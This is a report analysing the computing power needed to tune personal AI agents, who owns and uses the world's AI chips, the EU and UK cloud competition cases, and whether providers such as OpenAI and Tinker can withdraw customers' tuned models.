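The 20% comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates the computing power that China's AI industry needs. It assumes that 10–30% of all the country's AI chips are running at any moment, and that 40–70% of those deployed for inference are. These ranges are based largely on conversations with people in the field, yet they dominate the result. Halving the central 20% would double ChinaTalk's national total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Tuning should keep more than 20% of its chips running, because a provider can tune at night when customers' agents are idle, and ChinaTalk assumes 80% for training.

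The training method matters most, because it can change the total by a factor of 480. An analyst who reads that a billion people will have "trained" agents should therefore first find out which kind of training is meant. The size of the chip stock gets far more attention, but it changes the share by only a third within Epoch AI's range.

If several assumptions are wrong, their errors multiply. Daily retuning at the highest chip time consistent with Tinker's price would take about 51 million H100s, more than three times the stock, even without reinforcement learning. Monthly retuning of the small model for one user in ten would take about 3,100 H100s.

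## Finding out who owns and who uses the hardware

Retuning an adapter every month for a billion people would occupy less than 1% of the world's AI chips, but the company offering the service would have to buy or rent those chips from someone. People commonly judge who could refuse to supply them by looking at who owns the chips, who uses them, who sells cloud services, or which country the machines are in. These four measures produce quite different results, and people often cite one when another is more relevant to their argument.

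The companies that own AI hardware can be different from those that use it, as a data centre in Abilene, Texas, shows. According to Epoch AI, Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own at least part of the site. Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips, which Nvidia designed, and OpenAI uses them but has no known stake in the site. These chips therefore count towards Oracle's total when chips are counted by owner, but towards OpenAI's when they are counted by user.

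| Measure | Leading figures | What it can tell an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Five hyperscalers: 71% at the end of 2025 | Who could supply or withhold hardware on a large scale |
| Chips used | OpenAI: about 11% at the end of 2025 | Which developers could tune and run agents for very many people |
| Cloud sales | Amazon 28%, Microsoft 21%, Google 14% in early 2026 | Where firms already keep their data and accounts |
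| Location | Countries grouped by the types of chip they host | Which government has authority over the building |

### Who owns the chips

The five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Google had about a quarter of the total.

Counting only Nvidia's chips would change the companies' ranking. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 in 2024, while Google bought 169,000, fewer than Meta or Amazon. Google leads overall because of its own TPUs, of which it added about two million a year in 2024 and 2025. In-house chips also raise the five companies' combined share, because the five own only around 60% of the computing power from Nvidia chips, while Epoch AI counts every TPU as Google's and every Trainium, Amazon's equivalent, as Amazon's.

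None of these companies publishes a full list of its chips, so Epoch AI works backwards from sales:

1. It estimates how many chips each designer sold, mostly from the designer's revenue and average prices.
2. It takes Nvidia's own statements about its largest customers, which have brought in about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024.
3. It divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, gave Microsoft 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data centres brought in about 88% of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was just over 21%.
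4. It compares the result with each company's capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's spending in the middle of an AI building boom. Epoch AI therefore raised the share to about 13%.
5. It converts revenue into chips. Hyperscalers pay 5–10% less per server than smaller clouds, which gets them 3–6% more chips for their money than the average price implies.
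6. It assigns in-house chips to the company that designed them and puts whatever remains under "other".

The total for the five is more reliable than the split between them, because Nvidia discloses something close to the total, though it doesn't always use the same categories. At different times, it has attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to exclude Meta, and to "hyperscalers", which Epoch AI takes to include it. The split for 2025 relies largely on estimates made in 2024 or early 2025. The AMD figures are even less reliable. They come mainly from one firm's estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI puts Meta's share of AMD's main AI chips in 2025 at between 30% and 60%.

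The trend may also be changing. Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026. If that continues, the five will need to keep adding in-house chips quickly to hold their share.

Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power belongs to owners that Epoch AI can't list in full, including dozens of small cloud providers, nationally backed projects and firms such as Tesla. Smuggling makes this group harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China illegally in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 that Chinese customers had bought officially since 2022. The high figure would mean China had five times as much Nvidia hardware as it bought officially. It would hardly change the 71%, because Epoch AI assumes the smuggled chips came through server assemblers and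 small Asian clouds, not the hyperscalers' orders.

CoreWeave, the largest of the specialist cloud providers, is easier to check because it publishes its power capacity. It had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. From the power each type of chip draws, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave was running about 781,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At rents of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, its fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion that year, and CoreWeave reported revenue of $5.1 billion. No comparable check exists for Google or Amazon, whose capital spending also covers other equipment and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

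### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in a list of hardware owners, but rank first and third in a list of users. Epoch AI's estimates of use, published in September 2026, cover research, training and inference on owned or rented chips. The last column compares them with the 16 million H100-equivalents probably in operation at the time.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of chips in operation |
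|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed in 2026. Its range is narrow because nearly all its chips are in two data centres near Memphis that Epoch AI tracks. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are much wider. Epoch AI explains that Google divides its chips among DeepMind, other internal work and cloud customers, and that outsiders have to guess the proportions.

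Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's computing power. If DeepMind was using the 1.58 million H100-equivalents shown in the table, Google had around 3.3 million running, or a fifth of the world's operating stock. The ownership data put Google's share at a quarter. The two figures are compatible, since the top of DeepMind's range would put Google's share at about a third.

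The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the chips in operation. Most of the world's AI chips were therefore used for work other than developing and running the best-known models.

Analysts can quickly check claims about a fleet against its power capacity. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which works out at about 920 H100-equivalents per megawatt. CoreWeave's fleet gives the same ratio, but this is only weak confirmation because Epoch AI made similar assumptions about chips in both calculations. OpenAI's ratio was only about 520 at the end of 2023 and 640 at the end of 2024, because older chips do less computing per watt. A company with 500 megawatts of AI capacity would therefore have roughly 450,000 H100-equivalents if its fleet dates from late 2025, but fewer if it is older.

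People who combine these lists often make two mistakes. One is to add users' totals to owners' totals. CoreWeave rents chips to OpenAI, so adding the two companies' totals would count some chips twice. The other is to compare chips in use with chips sold. OpenAI used 11% of the 16 million chips operating at the end of 2025, but only 9% if its chips are divided by the 20 million sold by then.

### How much is left for everyone else

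If the hyperscalers own 71% of the 16 million, other owners have about 4.6 million H100-equivalents. The population estimates show what that could support:

| Task for a billion users, with 32 billion active parameters | H100s needed | Share of the chips that hyperscalers don't own |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly adapter training | 123,000 | 3% |
| Running each agent at a million tokens a day, without caching | 1.85 million | 40% |
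| Monthly reinforcement learning for each user | 59 million | 1,280% |

Even a very concentrated market has plenty of capacity for simple adapter training. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave alone had six times the capacity needed. The hyperscalers matter far more for running the agents than for training them.

The 4.6 million figure overstates what a newcomer could rent. Part of that capacity is in China, SpaceXAI was using most of its own chips, and CoreWeave has contracts with existing customers. A small tuning service needs chips that are available next month at a price it can pay, and the ownership data don't show how many of those there are.

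### Cloud sales

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 28% of the global cloud market in the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft's Azure had 21% and Google Cloud had 14%, according to Statista figures in CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. Most of the services in these figures, such as storage, databases and ordinary websites, have nothing to do with AI. Meta owns many chips but doesn't appear in the figures because it had no cloud business of this kind.

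Regional figures also differ. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* gives European shares of 30% for AWS and 25% for Azure. *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), covers a narrower market, raw computing and storage in the UK and the European Economic Area. AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of that market in 2024. Google had 5–10%, compared with a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but neither figure is wrong because they measure different things.

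Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. The three global shares give 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421, and smaller rivals add little because squaring gives small shares little weight. The CMA's ranges give at least 900 + 900 + 25 = 1,825. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so whether the industry meets that definition depends on which market is measured.

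Cloud providers' market shares are still useful for judging where customized agents are tuned and run, because an agent works with its owner's documents and accounts. A firm that keeps these on Azure will find it easiest to tune and run its agent there, even if a specialist provider has cheaper chips.

### Location

A government can send inspectors to a building in its territory, no matter who owns the chips inside. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins tried to map which countries have this power over AI chips, using a census of the places where the largest cloud companies offered them. They called countries "Compute North" if they had chips suited to developing models, "Compute South" if their chips were more useful for running models, and "Compute Desert" if they had no AI chips in public clouds.

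The census recorded which types of chip a cloud offered in each place, but not how many. After two years of very fast building, it is probably out of date. The distinction between chips that can train models and chips that can only run them also matters less for adapters than for base models. Training an adapter takes little more memory than running the model, so a country with chips good enough to run a model could usually tune it for its own people.

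Newer evidence on location is scattered. Nvidia uses the label "sovereign AI" for projects meant to increase a country's own AI capacity. These projects brought in 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, and Nvidia named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main sources of demand. Epoch AI notes that the term has no clear definition, and that companies own most of the hardware even when a government promotes the project.

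A chip's user may also be in a different country from the chip. Some Chinese companies reportedly rent leading American chips in data centres outside China, which US export rules still allowed in early 2026. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is one of Oracle's cloud customers. A map of data centres lists this capacity under the host country, and a count by owner lists it under Oracle, but neither shows that a Chinese firm is using it.

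### Contracts between developers and clouds

Developers that rent chips sign long contracts with the chips' owners, some of which have also invested in the developers. The best public account of the terms is a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which covers three partnerships. The FTC had ordered the companies to hand over documents in 2024. According to the public figures the report collects, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google.

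The contracts required the developers to spend a large part of this money on their investor's cloud. FTC staff call this circular spending. It complicates the market shares, because a cloud company that invests in a developer can get some of its own money back as cloud sales.

In return, the developers got computing power at a discount. The investors got equity, a share of revenue, varying rights to be consulted and, in some cases, exclusive or preferential treatment. They could also see sensitive technical and financial information about developers whose models compete with their own. The staff warned that exclusivity, spending commitments and technical differences between clouds could make it harder for a developer to switch providers.

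The FTC report makes no finding that anyone broke the law, and some of the terms apply to only one or two of the partnerships. Commissioner Ferguson, joined by a second commissioner, dissented in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). *Cloud and Competition Policy* (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025) described the report's significance as uncertain under the Trump administration. The companies' documents extend only to September 2024, and the developers have found more suppliers since.

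Epoch AI reports that OpenAI now rents computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. It also reports that SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with SpaceX's own.

Anthropic has also started buying chips. In late 2025 and early 2026, it ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUv7 chips through Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs and sells them. Epoch AI estimates that the one gigawatt planned for 2026 would take about 600,000 chips, or 10–20% of the year's TPU production. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, those chips would equal about 1.4 million H100s, more than Anthropic's estimated total use at the end of 2025. Owning chips would protect Anthropic if a company that rents chips to it refused to renew a contract, but Anthropic would still need Google's designs for the next generation.

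Someone with a customized agent on Claude or ChatGPT depends less on any single cloud company than in 2024, because the model's developer can move work between several. But the agent's owner still depends on that developer and has no say in its cloud contracts.

### Nvidia and the rival chips

A tuning service that avoids the hyperscalers will probably still depend on Nvidia, whose chips supply most of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia supports specialist clouds, partly by investing in them, to keep a few powerful buyers from dominating its market. Its promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity fits this account. Nvidia also rents computing power from specialist clouds for some of its own research.

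Chips that compete with Nvidia's do little to spread ownership. Omdia estimates that in 2024 Meta bought about half of AMD's MI300X chips, Microsoft 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Google and Amazon considered offering AMD's AI chips on their clouds but dropped the idea because few customers wanted them. Huawei sells its AI chips almost entirely within China. Google's TPUs were available only through its own cloud until the Anthropic orders. So customers who choose a non-Nvidia chip often end up renting from one of the five hyperscalers.

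Hyperscalers that design their own chips still depend on Nvidia. Google had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200s by August 2024, and one industry analyst says it keeps buying Nvidia's chips because it can't get enough of its own TPUs to fill its data centres.

### The European Union's case

Competition authorities have concentrated on cloud services, where customers complain that leaving a provider is difficult. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services under the Digital Markets* (2025) announced two investigations into whether AWS and Azure are gatekeepers, and a third into whether the DMA's current duties suit cloud services.

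On 25 June 2026, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) provisionally concluded that both companies' cloud services qualify for gatekeeper status under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Neither meets the DMA's numerical thresholds, so the case depends on a broader judgement of their position. The Commission points to their large, established customer bases, high switching costs and investments that have outpaced their competitors'. It also considers their AI tools and partnerships a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud provider.

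The CMA had reached a different view eleven months earlier. It found that AI played only a limited role in customers' choice of cloud provider and that a few model developers accounted for most AI chip rentals. The CMA expected this to change, and demand has grown rapidly since then, which makes the Commission's view more plausible for 2026. The Commission's view is still preliminary, and the companies dispute it.

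Amazon replied that the DMA's burden could harm Europe's competitiveness, Maruccia reports in *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*. AWS also argues that the European market is competitive and that another EU law, the Data Act, already sets rules for connecting clouds. Microsoft complained that the Commission had overlooked the growth of Google Cloud and Gemini. That complaint has some support in the global figures but much less in the CMA's European figures.

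On 30 November, CNA carried a Reuters report that the Commission was set to confirm the designations within weeks and add conditions for cloud services, which Reuters's sources declined to describe. The decision was still pending in early December. If the Commission confirms the designations, the companies will have six months to comply or face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

### The British case

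The CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider each year. It put this down partly to egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out, and partly to technical differences that force customers to rebuild their systems. AWS and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% above a competitive level, British customers would pay about £500 million more a year.

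Its investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board instead chose voluntary steps, listed in its *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (2026). British customers who leave AWS or Azure, or stop using a single service there, can move their data out free for at least 180 days, up from 90 at AWS and 60 at Microsoft. Both companies also agreed to charge no more than cost for data that moves between clouds in regular use, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

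AWS called its discussions with the CMA productive and transparent, according to The Stack. Microsoft pointed out that it had already abolished fees for customers who move their data elsewhere, and that AI tools are making such moves easier. Critics wanted the CMA to go further. Kirkwood (2026), in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, stresses that the board departed from its own investigators' advice, and quotes the French cloud company OVHcloud as saying that technical barriers are the most important obstacle. Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* reports that the decision was broadly welcomed, but that there were doubts about how effective the measures would be.

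Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* that by the first progress check in October, the companies had dropped the switching fees and begun connecting their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins and access across clouds. It plans another update in spring 2027 and may still open a full investigation.

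On the same day, the CMA proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, including Windows, Office and its database and security products. The law firm Macfarlanes expects a final decision by 13 February 2027 (*Windows Of Opportunity*, 2026). Microsoft charges Amazon and Google more for some of this software than it charges its own cloud customers. The CMA is considering requiring Microsoft to license the software on fair terms whichever cloud it runs on, and to give other companies' AI tools the same access to Office as its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft rejects the CMA's analysis and says its products, including Copilot, are open and work with others.

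### Whether the remedies would help someone move a tuned agent

Egress fees were never much of an obstacle to moving an adapter. At an assumed ten cents a gigabyte, transferring a 50-megabyte adapter would cost half a cent, and transferring the adapters of 10,000 customers would cost $50. Even a full copy of Kimi K2, at two terabytes, would cost $200. The fees matter for a firm that has to move a large archive along with its agent.

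The harder problems are getting the adapter file from the tuning service, finding another provider that runs the same base model, and reconnecting the agent to its owner's mailbox and documents.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Help with moving a tuned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Free data transfer on leaving AWS or Azure in the UK | In effect | Very little, except for large archives |
| Direct connections between clouds | Begun | Some, if the agent moves but the data stays behind |
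| Easier management of logins across clouds | Requested by the CMA | Useful, because the agent needs permission to reach its owner's files |
| DMA duties on portability and interoperability | Decision pending | Uncertain until the Commission settles how they apply to tuned weights |
| Equal access to Office for other companies' AI tools | Under consideration | Useful for an agent that works on Office documents |

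None of the published measures expressly requires a tuning service to hand over an adapter. To comply with the EU's Data Act, AWS has published a register of the formats in which customers can export their data. The CMA doesn't mention tuned weights in its description of the register. These weights come partly from the customer's data and partly from the provider's training. A regulator that wanted to help the owners of customized agents could start by saying whether such weights count as the customer's data.

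Even a right to the file would be of little use to someone whose adapter fits a private model, because no other company could run the adapter. Having the file solves most of the problem if the adapter fits a popular open-weight model. After that, the most useful remedy may well come from the case about Microsoft's business software, because an agent moved to a new cloud still has to open its owner's documents.

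## Judging whether a provider can block or withdraw a customized agent

Even a small supplier can stop an agent if no other company can do its part, so market share alone doesn't show which suppliers have that power. An analyst has to work out what each supplier of a particular agent could do to it, and how long the owner would need to replace that supplier.

### A test for each supplier

The test has five questions, which apply to every company in the chain, from the owner of the chips to the firm that connects the mailbox.

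1. Can it refuse? A supplier may turn away new customers, or keep running an agent but stop retraining it.
2. Can it raise the price, and by how much before the owner would do better to leave?
3. Can it change the base model, either by replacing it or by removing something the agent relied on?
4. Can it switch the agent off? If so, how much notice has it promised, and did it keep that promise last time?
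5. How long would a replacement take, including retraining, testing and reconnecting the owner's accounts?

The effect of losing a supplier depends on both how much notice it gives and how long a replacement takes. If the supplier gives three months' notice and a replacement takes six weeks, the owner has extra work but the agent keeps running. If a replacement takes six months, the owner has no agent for three months. If nobody else can supply what the agent needs, it is a bottleneck for that agent regardless of the supplier's market share.

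How long it takes to replace an agent depends largely on what the owner has kept. An owner who has the adapter and the base model's weights needs only another computer. An owner who has only the training data has to retrain, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning also requires the program that scored its attempts. An owner who kept nothing has to start again.

### OpenAI's tuning service

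OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o to every paying developer in August 2024. Customers uploaded examples, and OpenAI trained the model and ran it on its own service. In its announcement, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI told customers in a passage about data privacy that tuned models "remain entirely under your control". Customers controlled their data but never received the weights. In May 2026, OpenAI added a notice to the announcement saying that it was winding down the service.

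OpenAI publishes a list of coming retirements, and an August version of it, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, also covers the models that stopped in October.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organizations that have never tuned a model can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organizations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't train any more |
| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini stop |
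| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start tuning jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | Tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini stop |

A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 just before the January cut-off will be able to use the tuned model for little more than a week. OpenAI's suggested replacement is GPT-6 Luna, which customers can't tune. Customers will have no OpenAI base model left to retrain on (Digital Matters, *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14*, 2026).

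OpenAI also gave less notice than it promises in its policy, which is at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. It announced the January shutdowns on 14 October, three months ahead, and gave no reason. The models that stopped in October had received the full six months. When applying the test to OpenAI, it is therefore safer to assume three months' notice.

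OpenAI's suggested replacements can also be short-lived. It recommended the untuned GPT-5.4 nano as a replacement for tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano. Before those versions stopped on 23 October, OpenAI had announced that GPT-5.4 nano would stop on 1 April 2027.

Customers also had trouble working out when their tuned models would stop running. OpenAI told them that tuned models would run until their base model was "deprecated", but it uses that word for the day it announces a retirement, not the day the model stops. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) found that OpenAI's list of retirements still carried an assurance from 2023 that tuned models were unaffected. The assurance applied only to earlier retirements, but a customer in a hurry could easily have relied on it.

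OpenAI said it was ending self-serve fine-tuning because few customers still needed it. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company's email to developers, which said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. The article also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI. Voss thinks a few firms, such as the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, while everyone else works on the software around the model.

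Some customers disagreed. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a user who creates characters with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 wrote that prompts and retrieval couldn't keep a personality consistent. A customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* asked whether the money spent on training had been wasted, and complained that the choice of models had already been limited to versions of GPT-4.1 for learning from examples and o4-mini for reinforcement learning.

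*The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) raises the broader objection that large developers increasingly train their models to work with their own scaffolding, which makes the models less adaptable to other scaffolding. If so, customers who write their own may need fine-tuning more than before. A handful of complaints can't show how many customers lost something they needed, but they fit the experimental evidence that retrieval is better at supplying facts than style.

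Customers also reported that OpenAI had changed tuned models while they were in use. According to several posts in *Fine-tuned Model Vision Capabilities Lost* (2026), tuned versions of GPT-4.1 accepted images until late January 2026, then began rejecting them or returning empty answers. One customer switched to an untuned model to keep working.

Replacing a tuned OpenAI model takes little computing power. Most customers should still have the examples they uploaded, and training an adapter on a million tokens takes minutes of chip time. Testing takes longer, and OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation platform to close on 30 November, so customers who ran their tests there also had to move them. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* estimates that a serious tuning project takes a quarter or two from data collection to release. A customer with clean data and good tests can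 skip much of that work, but three months leaves other customers little time to spare.

### What the other large companies let customers tune

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and has kept the tuned versions running for longer. Under a June 2026 Microsoft schedule, tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini are due to run until October 2027, and existing customers can train them until at least April. Microsoft had also extended its dates. In February, a post on its blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), gave March 2027 as the end date for tuned GPT-4o.

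OpenAI's customers can't move a tuned model to Azure, because they have only the training data. They would have to train again as new Azure customers, which Microsoft's schedule allowed only until the base model retired. For GPT-4.1, that retirement date was 14 October 2026, the same day OpenAI announced that it would shut the model down. If Microsoft kept to its schedule, customers who waited for OpenAI's announcement were too late to retrain on Azure.

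Microsoft chooses which customers can fine-tune newer models. It says that in May it made reinforcement learning on GPT-5 available to customers it approves. The open-weight models it offers for tuning include Qwen3 32B and Ministral 3B.

Amazon offers a wider choice. In mid-2026, its Bedrock service let customers tune Amazon's own Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 (AWS, *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*). Amazon's SageMaker service added 12 open-weight models in March, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Bedrock also offers reinforcement learning on open-weight models through APIs compatible with OpenAI's, so a developer who leaves OpenAI can keep some of the old code (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with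 OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026).

Google still let business customers tune Gemini through its Vertex AI service in May, Sawers reports. Anthropic doesn't offer tuning through its own service, according to Shankaran, the founder of the AI company CallSphere. The only Claude model customers can tune is Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, and only through Bedrock in one American region.

The private models that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic let anyone tune are small or old, so a customer usually can't get a personal version of a leading private model at any price.

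### Tinker

Tinker, the tuning service from Thinking Machines, trains adapters for open-weight models, and customers can download the adapters and run them with any provider. The adapter file is in a standard format that common free software can read (Huynh, 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*). Customers can also export a full copy of the model with the adapter merged in. An owner who wants to retrain elsewhere has to rewrite the training code, because it uses Tinker's own commands.

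Tinker raised its prices on 17 July 2026, citing the rising cost of computing power. On most models, prices rose by about 50% for reading and generating text and 10% for training. The effect on a customer's bill depends on the training method. The cost of tuning Kimi K2.6 on a million tokens rose from $4.40 to $4.84, which few owners would notice. The cost of reinforcement learning on 320 million tokens rose more sharply, from about $2,580 to $3,310, because the model must first generate the text. On GPT-OSS-120B, the price of generating text nearly doubled.

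Tinker also changes its base models often. On 12 June 2026 it retired 20 of them, including six versions of Llama. In *Model Deprecations*, Thinking Machines says it will try to give advance notice but sets no minimum period, and it advises customers not to depend on any particular model. The recommended replacements can be quite different. For Llama 3.2 1B, which is small enough to run on a phone, Thinking Machines recommended a Qwen model with nine times as many weights.

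Tinker's retirement of Llama 3.1 8B on 12 June was much less serious for owners of adapters for that model than a shutdown at OpenAI. They lost one place to retrain, but their adapters and the base model still worked elsewhere, and Together AI was still selling tuning for the model in late November. However, several hosts can drop a model at about the same time. Microsoft had scheduled Llama 3.1 8B to leave its service on 13 June.

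Owners have this protection only if they download their adapters. Tinker stores up to 100 gigabytes or 100 checkpoints (saved versions of an adapter) for free, according to Thinking Machines' *What's new*. When a customer on the free plan reaches either limit, Tinker saves one last checkpoint and stops the training session. A firm with a 50-megabyte adapter for each of 200 employees would need the paid plan, at about a dollar a month. A second copy on the firm's own disk costs almost nothing, and with it the firm would no longer depend on Tinker's storage.

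Under the supplier test, Tinker can refuse customers, raise prices and drop a base model, but it can't switch off an agent that runs somewhere else. Moving the agent to another host might take an afternoon if that host already has the base model loaded, but moving the training could take weeks.

### An open-weight model on rented or owned machines

An owner can also run free training software on a rented chip instead of using a tuning service. The company that rents out the chip can end the contract or raise the price, but it doesn't choose the base model. An owner who keeps a copy of the base model and the adapter can move the agent to another company's chip within hours, if one is available.

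Huynh estimates that an A100 rented at $1.30 an hour can train an adapter for a model with eight billion weights on 14 million tokens an hour. Huynh works for Beam, which rents out chips, but the speed is plausible because, at 4 FLOP per weight per token, it requires 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 40% of the A100's peak. The training would cost about a fifth of Tinker's price, as long as the chip stays busy. Huynh estimates that renting becomes cheaper than Tinker once the chip is in use 40–50% of the time.

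Nobody can remotely withdraw an agent that runs entirely on its owner's computer. If the chip broke, the agent would stop until the owner bought or rented another chip, and a higher chip price would affect the owner only then.

The developer of the base model can't recall the copy, either, though a firm should check the model's licence. Willison notes that Thinking Machines' Inkling, for example, has the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification without a time limit. A developer can still stop publishing new versions, which would leave the agent on an ageing model until its owner retrained it on another.

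### Why an adapter doesn't fit another model

An adapter's corrections have to match the base model's matrices in size and number. A correction for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can't be added to one with 5,120, and corrections for a 33rd layer can't be applied to a model that has only 32.

Even two models of the same size usually can't share an adapter, because training determines what each position in a token's list of numbers means. The 17th number might help track how formal a text is in one model and whether a noun is plural in another. An adapter that makes emails less formal by changing the 17th number in the first model would do something different in the second. An adapter might work on a new version of its own base model if the developer had changed the weights only slightly, but the adapter's owner would have to test that.

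Researchers are trying to move adapters to new models without retraining them. PortLLM adds the old adapter to an updated version of the same model. LoRA-X restricts the adapter to directions already present in the base model's weights, then transfers it only to layers of the new model that are similar enough to the old model's. In tianpan.co's view, however, a new base model still means a new training run in commercial use.

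An owner whose provider is about to retire the base model can retrain, stay on the old model for as long as it runs, or give up tuning and use a newer model with written instructions. tianpan.co recommends comparing the old tuned model with the new untuned one on the owner's own tasks. If the old one is only slightly better, retraining may cost more than it is worth.

Retraining is easiest with the original data. An owner who has lost it can send the old agent many requests, save its answers and train the new model on them, but only if the old agent is still running and the provider's terms allow it.

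The same approach could greatly reduce the computing power needed to replace an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose the owner saves one successful attempt of 10,000 tokens for each of 2,000 tasks. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, training a new adapter on these 20 million tokens would take 1.8 H100-hours, compared with 43 for repeating the reinforcement learning. The copy might do worse than the original on unfamiliar tasks, so the owner should test it on tasks outside the saved set.

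### What smaller hardware can do

Memory is the limiting factor on small machines. The four-bit figures below assume the same ratio of weights to memory as when researchers fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on a chip with 48 gigabytes of memory.

| Hardware | Largest model for which it can train an adapter |
|---|---|
| Phone | About 1 billion weights |
| Gaming card with 24 GB | 8 billion weights, or about 32 billion in four-bit form |
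| Workstation chip with 48 GB | 65 billion weights in four-bit form |
| One rented A100 or H100 with 80 GB | 30 billion weights, or about 110 billion in four-bit form |
| 64 H800s | Kimi K2, with a trillion weights, including reinforcement learning |

Each of these can also run the model it tunes, because running the model takes no more memory than training it unless the agent's history is very long.

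A gaming card that reached a tenth of the speed assumed for an H100 would train an adapter for a model with eight billion weights on a million tokens in 13 minutes. A phone that performed a trillion useful FLOP per second would take a little over an hour to do the same for a model with one billion weights, though heat and battery life would probably slow it down. Running the agent is harder than training it. Panza reports a speed of 16 tokens a second on a MacBook. At that speed, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens a day would need about an hour and three-quarters for the writing alone.

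People could also pool their machines, with each holding a few layers of a large model. Kimi K2 takes up 520 gigabytes in four-bit form, so it would fit on about 30 gaming cards with some space to spare. The machines have to pass the intermediate result down the whole chain to write each token. If every step over the internet takes 30 milliseconds, a token takes 0.9 seconds, and a 100-token email takes a minute and a half. Any of the 30 owners could stop the agent by switching off their computer, unless someone else held a copy of the same layers.

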